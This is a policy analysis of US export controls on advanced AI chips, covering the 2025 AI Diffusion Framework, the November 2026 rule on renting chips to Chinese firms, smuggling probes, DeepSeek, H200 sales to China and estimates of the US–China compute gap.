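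CNAS's *Five Objectives to Guide U.S. AI Diffusion* (2025) defended the framework with reservations, endorsing its security aims and saying it could help preserve American leadership "despite its risks."

### The withdrawal of May 2025

On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would rescind the framework and told its enforcement staff not to enforce it in the meantime. BIS called the framework "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised a much simpler replacement. *Trump Administration Discards Proposed Framework for Preventing Diversion of AI Tech* (2025), a brief from the Washington think tank FDD, also found the framework too rigid but pointed out that the administration had offered no clear alternative.

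The replacement took 18 months. The framework stayed on the books during that time, and companies had to judge for themselves how much legal risk to take, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Some were unsure whether older rules still applied. Another firm, Crowell & Moring (2026), describes guidance that BIS issued on May 31, 2026 to settle one such question: a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary still needed a license to obtain advanced chips, as it had since November 2023. But a Chinese company that could not buy chips in Singapore might still rent them there from someone else. (BIS handled direct sales to China separately, in BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).)

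### Megaspeed

Megaspeed International is a Singapore data center company that US officials suspect of passing Nvidia chips to China. In November 2026, the Commerce and Justice departments confirmed a criminal investigation into possible export violations involving the company. EconoTimes' *U.S. Justice Department Leads Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Chip Sales* (2026) reports that Commerce began looking into Megaspeed in 2024, after the department's monitoring raised concerns. Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). Senator Maria Cantwell has criticized how Commerce handled restrictions on Megaspeed, and The Express Tribune's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026) reports divisions within the administration over the affair.

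The case also raises doubts about how well sellers check their customers, and export controls rely on those checks.

Other evidence of diversion appeared around the same time. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports charges against a Chinese national over 917 smuggled servers, and says that Megaspeed will audit its inventory to account for every restricted chip. If each server held eight H100s, a common design, the servers would contain about 7,300 chips, or 15 percent of the framework's cap for a country. Yang (2026), in *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show*, gives evidence of buyers inside China.

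The framework would have come too late to stop most of Megaspeed's purchases. Singapore was in the middle group, so from May 15, 2025 an exporter would have needed a license to send the company more than about 1,700 H100s a year, and officials who already had suspicions could have refused. But Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed within weeks of that date. The case supports requiring licenses for countries like Singapore, but it is much weaker evidence on whether Poland needed a cap.

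### The November 2026 rule

BIS released its replacement rule in mid-November 2026, and it took effect on November 19. BIS (2026) said that the National Security Council and the Treasury had ordered and written the rule. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen BIS issue a rule it had not written. The statement suggests that BIS, which must enforce the rule, wanted to distance itself from it. That is not encouraging for a policy that, as Buchanan told CSIS, depends on robust enforcement.

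According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires a supplier to get a license if it knows that its chips will go into a data center that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country. The rule applies anywhere in the world, and it also covers data centers that take on Chinese customers after buying the chips. Data centers that already served such customers have 90 days, or until mid-February 2027, to get a license.

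Twelve million TPP is about 760 H100s. Running at 40 percent of their rated speed, they could repeat GPT-3's training in 12 days, but would need more than ten years to reach 10²⁶ operations. The threshold therefore allows modest commercial use but rules out unlicensed training of a frontier model in one place. BIS adds together data centers that are linked to work as one, but a Chinese company could still rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected operators. Without fast links between the sites, the chips would be poorly suited to training a large model, but they could run one.

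The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers more likely than most countries to be used for diversion. Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports. Countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or new license requirements.

| | Framework, January 2025 | Rule of November 2026 |
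|---|---|---|
| Countries where buyers need a license | All, with an exemption for 18 partners | Countries already covered before the framework, plus five more |
| National caps | 790 million TPP for each middle-group country | None |
| Small orders | Exempt up to 26.9 million TPP a year | Exemption removed |
| American operators abroad | Approval, security standards and limits on location | Exempt in the five countries, with monthly reports |
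| Chips rented to Chinese companies | Limits on training the most advanced closed models | License above 12 million TPP, except for recommendation systems used by shops and social media |
| Weights of closed models | License required worldwide | Control removed |

The new rule meets most of the companies' objections. Poland can buy as many chips as it can pay for, and American cloud companies can expand in Malaysia without a license. The rule is also stricter on renting chips, which the framework mostly didn't restrict. It largely drops the framework's effort to steer the biggest data centers to the United States and its partners.

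Both approaches depend on knowing who the customer is. The new license requirement for rented chips applies only when the supplier has "knowledge" of how the data center will use them, and a Chinese company that rents through a front in a third country will try to keep the supplier from finding out. The rule also includes claims about the legal status of earlier rentals to Chinese companies, which Morrison Foerster calls "significant but contestable." Operators may therefore have to defend deals they believed were legal when they made them.

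BIS kept some of the framework's legal text. It deleted the control on model weights and several license exemptions, but kept an exemption that lets manufacturers move chips between countries during production. More importantly, it kept the framework's version of the foreign direct product rule, which covers advanced chips wherever they are going. Most buyers outside the listed countries don't need a license today, but a later administration can require one without first extending American law to chips made in Taiwan.

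## DeepSeek, chip sales to China and the evidence on the controls

A week after BIS published the AI Diffusion Framework, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons through a problem in writing before it answers. R1 performed nearly as well as OpenAI's o1, the best-known American model of that kind, and anyone could download it for free. On January 27, 2025, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value. Many investors and commentators concluded that Chinese companies could now build leading models without many advanced chips, and that the controls had therefore failed.

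Most of their evidence came from V3, the model underneath R1, which DeepSeek had released in December 2024. DeepSeek reported that the final training run took 2.788 million chip-hours on 2,048 H800s, a chip Nvidia had designed with slower links to get around the 2022 rule. At $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $5.6 million. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, which saves a great deal of calculation. The engineers also had the chips exchange data while calculating, so the slower links delayed training only slightly.

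Training takes about six operations per active parameter per word-piece, and V3 learned from 14.8 trillion word-pieces:

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

That is about 11 times GPT-3's total, but only 3 percent of the reporting threshold in the 2023 executive order.

The $5.6 million excludes salaries, earlier experiments and the cost of buying the chips. DeepSeek could also buy H800s legally until the autumn of 2023. V3 is good evidence that the 2022 rule had a loophole, but much weaker evidence about the 2023 rule, which BIS used to close that loophole 14 months before V3 came out.

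### Buchanan's answer

Klein (2025) asked Buchanan about DeepSeek in a March interview, *The Government Knows AGI is Coming*. Buchanan said the White House had been watching the company since late 2023. Its chief executive had named chips as its main constraint, and it had obtained some chips legally and others, apparently, through smugglers. He thought V3 deserved more attention than R1, which built on V3 and needed little extra computing power. American companies' algorithms were improving too, so he saw no reason to loosen the controls.

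Amy Zegart, a political scientist at Stanford, told the Hoover Institution that the university's AI faculty had followed DeepSeek for a couple of years, but that the company surprised investors and the CIA. If she is right, the White House's knowledge of DeepSeek had not spread far through the government. Either way, the fact that the White House was watching DeepSeek is not evidence that the controls worked on it.

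The remark by DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, is better evidence because he made it in 2024, before his company became part of the American debate. He may still have had a reason to exaggerate if he hoped for help from Beijing. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which Buchanan now advises, went further than Buchanan. ChinaTalk quotes him as writing that DeepSeek's releases made export controls "even more existentially important than they were a week ago." He expected several companies to match V3's quality cheaply while spending far more on stronger models.

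Buchanan's answer could explain almost any outcome. If DeepSeek fell behind, he could say a shortage of chips held it back, and if it kept up, he could credit legal chips, smuggled chips or clever engineers and argue that Washington should tighten the controls.

Still, the claim that computing power limits Chinese developers is testable. If it is true, Chinese companies should keep seeking foreign chips even at high cost, and they have. The gap between American and Chinese models should also widen, after some delay, when the gap in computing power widens, but so far it hasn't clearly done so. R1 came out four months after OpenAI's first public reasoning model, and by one measure the best Chinese open model was about three months behind in December 2026. Defenders can reply that the controls were never strict enough for a fair test, because so many routes to American chips stayed open. That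 reply is reasonable for 2025 and 2026, but it would be much less so after two years of strict enforcement.

### From the H20 to the H200

The Trump administration first tightened the controls, with a license requirement in April 2025 that blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China. In July it said it would allow those sales again. In December, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, President Trump said that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200.

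The H200 was a much bigger concession. It has the H100's processor with more and faster memory, and its TPP of 15,832 is more than three times the 2023 limit and almost seven times the H20's. BIS began reviewing export applications individually in January 2026. Nvidia had to bring the chips from Taiwan through the United States so that the government could collect a 25 percent tariff, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report. Nvidia still could not sell its newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips to China.

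In November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee published the license records. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reports that companies had asked to send 3.4 million chips to China and that BIS approved 879,868 of them between December 2025 and May 2026. The approved total covers Nvidia's H200 and AMD's equivalent, the MI325X. It is more than 17 times the number of H100s that Poland could have bought on ordinary licenses under the AI Diffusion Framework.

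Tencent received approval for 150,000 chips, Alibaba for 75,000, Baidu for 43,000 and BYD for 4,000. All four are on the Pentagon's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies, though some were added only after BIS approved their licenses. Together they account for 31 percent of the approvals. Chris McGuire, who worked on the original controls with Buchanan, said this raised doubts about whether Commerce had done any serious security review. Brian Mast, the committee's chairman, said two other firms named in Nvidia's applications were suspected smuggling fronts. Every application listed the risk of diversion as low.

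Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at Bernstein, saw the same records as a sign of restraint because BIS had approved only about one chip in four. Nvidia said its shipments were limited, legal and authorized.

Far fewer chips reached Chinese data centers than BIS approved. In July 2026 the Commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that very few H200s had arrived in mainland China or Hong Kong, according to Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported the first deliveries in August. By November, about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because the Chinese government would not approve large-scale imports. Several big internet companies had received about 10,000 each, five times the number of chips that DeepSeek used to train V3.

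Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of these chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25. On November 17 its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping them but did not explain why. Congress may make the halt permanent. The Korea Times' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) describes at least four bills, including one to give Congress more power over chip exports and another to make companies track their chips. Republicans want to attach restrictions to the annual defense bill.

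### Would sales keep China dependent?

Huang and David Sacks argued that selling chips to China serves American security because developers write software for the chips they have. If Chinese developers use Nvidia's chips, they argued, Huawei loses customers and the revenue to improve its own, and China keeps relying on a supplier that Washington controls. Huang told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country," according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). In The Ringer's *American Democracy as We Know It Might Not Survive This Technology* (2026), Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, similarly says the administration took from Silicon Valley the idea of building a global ecosystem around American chips.

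Sacks had left his job as White House AI adviser by June 2026, though he still has influence there.

The argument already had a problem before the scandal. A country becomes dependent only if its government allows it, and Beijing kept most of the H200s out. It let in enough to help its leading companies while reserving most of the market for Chinese chipmakers. This fits Tarun Chhabra's description of China's habit of buying a product until it can make its own.

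Huang's defenders can answer that Beijing had already learned from three years of American controls not to rely on Nvidia, so the experiment came too late. That is possible. Chinese companies plainly wanted the chips, and without the controls Beijing might have let them buy more. But Huang's argument was meant to justify sales in 2026, and by then Beijing had already decided not to rely on Nvidia.

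Sales also help Chinese companies, because a chip good enough to keep them from switching to Huawei is good enough to train a better model. Washington can use their dependence as leverage only if it is willing to stop the sales. Supporters of the policy have not shown that this future leverage is worth more than the capability China gains in the meantime.

### A large lead in chips and a small one in models

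Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on December 2, 2026, compares the computing power installed in the United States with the total available to Chinese companies, including what they rent abroad. Rhodium models two policies. In one, President Trump makes deals with Beijing and lets Chinese companies rent chips from big American cloud providers. In the other, Washington restricts remote access, stops smuggling and withdraws the H200 licenses.

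| US computing power as a multiple of China's | 2027 | 2030, weak Chinese chip production | 2030, strong Chinese chip production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deals with Beijing | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict enforcement | 12 | 17 | 5 |

Strict enforcement doubles the ratio of American to Chinese computing power in 2027, from 6 to 12. If the American total stays about the same, this means roughly half of the computing power Chinese companies would otherwise have that year comes from smuggled chips, rented chips and H200s. By 2030, Chinese chip production matters as much as American policy. The ratio is 5 if the US makes deals and Chinese factories do badly, and also 5 if the US is strict and the factories do well. This supports Buchanan's view in 2020 that chipmaking machines were the more important thing to withhold.

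The ratios are easier to compare with the gap in models when they are converted into time. At the fivefold yearly growth that Epoch AI estimates for frontier training, a country with a sixth of its rival's computing power is

ln 6 ÷ ln 5 ≈ 1.1 years

behind, or about 13 months. The conversion is rough, because both countries divide their chips among many companies and use a large share of them to run models for customers.

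The measured gap in models is much shorter. In "How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?" (December 2026), machine learning researcher Sebastian Raschka used general benchmark scores to calculate that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. In October, Epoch AI put open models six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. In June, Sacks put the overall American lead at six to nine months, according to Moriarty (2026), in *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*.

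All of these figures probably understate the American lead, since the top American laboratories have stronger models that they haven't released. The figures also measure only how good a model is, not how many copies its owner can run. A country with six times the chips can run far more AI agents at once, even if each is only slightly better.

### How Chinese developers stay close

Stockpiles of legal chips explain a good deal of DeepSeek's success in 2024 and less of what has happened since. If the compute needed for a frontier training run grows fivefold a year, a stockpile that matched the best training cluster in late 2023 would supply less than 1 percent of what a run needs three years later.

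Smuggling and remote access give Chinese developers access to newer chips. Megaspeed, the Singapore company under criminal investigation, may have done both, and Commerce added it to the Entity List on November 23, 2026. Rhodium says any coherent policy, including one of selling more chips, requires closing both routes. The November 2026 rule on rented chips is too new to have affected any Chinese model, but it would affect even a training run as economical as DeepSeek's if the developer rented its chips in one place abroad. V3's cluster had a TPP of 32 million, nearly three times the rule's threshold.

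Chinese developers can also copy American models by collecting their answers and training on them, a method called distillation. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers and supports strict export controls, said in February 2026 that DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI (the maker of the Kimi models) had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Distillation could help explain why the gap in models stays small while the gap in chips is large, because a company that copies the leader can skip much of the leader's research. It is less useful for overtaking the leader. Chip controls do little to prevent distillation, so a government worried about copying needs other measures, such as better checks on who holds an account.

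Better algorithms certainly contributed to V3, but they are a less convincing explanation for a gap that stays small for two years. DeepSeek published its methods, so American companies could adopt them, while closed American laboratories keep many of their own improvements private. For algorithms alone to offset a sixfold disadvantage in chips, Chinese laboratories would need to develop methods six times as efficient as their rivals' and keep that advantage.

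No public data separate these causes. Smuggling and renting suggest that the shortage is real, since companies are unlikely to pay middlemen and risk prosecution for chips they don't need. There is better evidence for Buchanan's claim that computing power constrains Chinese developers than for the stronger claim that the controls have produced a large lead in AI. Testing the stronger claim would require knowing how good Chinese models would be today if Nvidia had been free to sell to everyone since 2022.

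### If superintelligence is not close

Researchers at Brookings have argued that the controls matter only if superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, is near. If progress slows, a follower has time to catch up and a lead of a few months matters little. They based this argument partly on the premise that progress had plateaued.

That premise is out of date. METR reported in November 2026 that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. That length rose from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours. If Chinese models follow the same path three months later, American models can handle tasks about 1.8 times as long (2^(3/3.6)). With a lag of six and a half months, the factor is 3.5.

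A lead also doesn't have to end in superintelligence to be useful, as Buchanan has said of the controls from the start. In cybersecurity, for example, if open models are six months behind at hacking, defenders have six months to find and fix weaknesses with the better models before anyone can download an equally good one.

The stakes would be higher if AI systems began to build their own successors without human help. Rhodium describes a dispute over whether this would give the first country to achieve it a decisive lead or only continue today's gradual progress. Anthropic and many supporters of controls think the United States has only a short time to use its advantage in chips. They also argue that it can slow its own development for safety only if China slows down too. Huang's side sees AI that builds its successors as a normal step in the technology's development, and thinks tighter controls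 would speed up China's move to its own chips.

### What the lead is for

Buchanan thinks the value of the time the United States gains from the controls depends on how it uses that time. In "The AI Grand Bargain" (*Foreign Affairs*, November/December 2025), he argues that government and industry have to work together on energy, security and the government's own use of AI.

Energy comes first in practice, because chips without electricity add nothing to total American computing power. Rhodium mentions a growing public backlash against new data centers, which could slow construction no matter how well BIS enforces its rules. Security matters because a spy who steals a model's weights gets the trained model without needing the chips used to train it.

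Buchanan told ChinaTalk that the United States is competing with China to build the best models, to spread them around the world and to use them for national security. Computing power helps most with the first. Buchanan said most about adoption. He is "deathly afraid" that American companies will invent AI and another country will work out how to fight with it. He compared this to the history of the tank, which Britain and France developed in the First World War and Germany used to overrun Europe in the Second.

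Buchanan wants the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to start using new models in classified work soon after their release and to redesign the work around them. He thinks this needs someone like Hyman Rickover, the admiral who built the US Navy's nuclear propulsion program. When Jordan Schneider asked whether the national security agencies have too many structural limits for that kind of effort, Buchanan said they probably do, though he had never worked in one and was not very confident.
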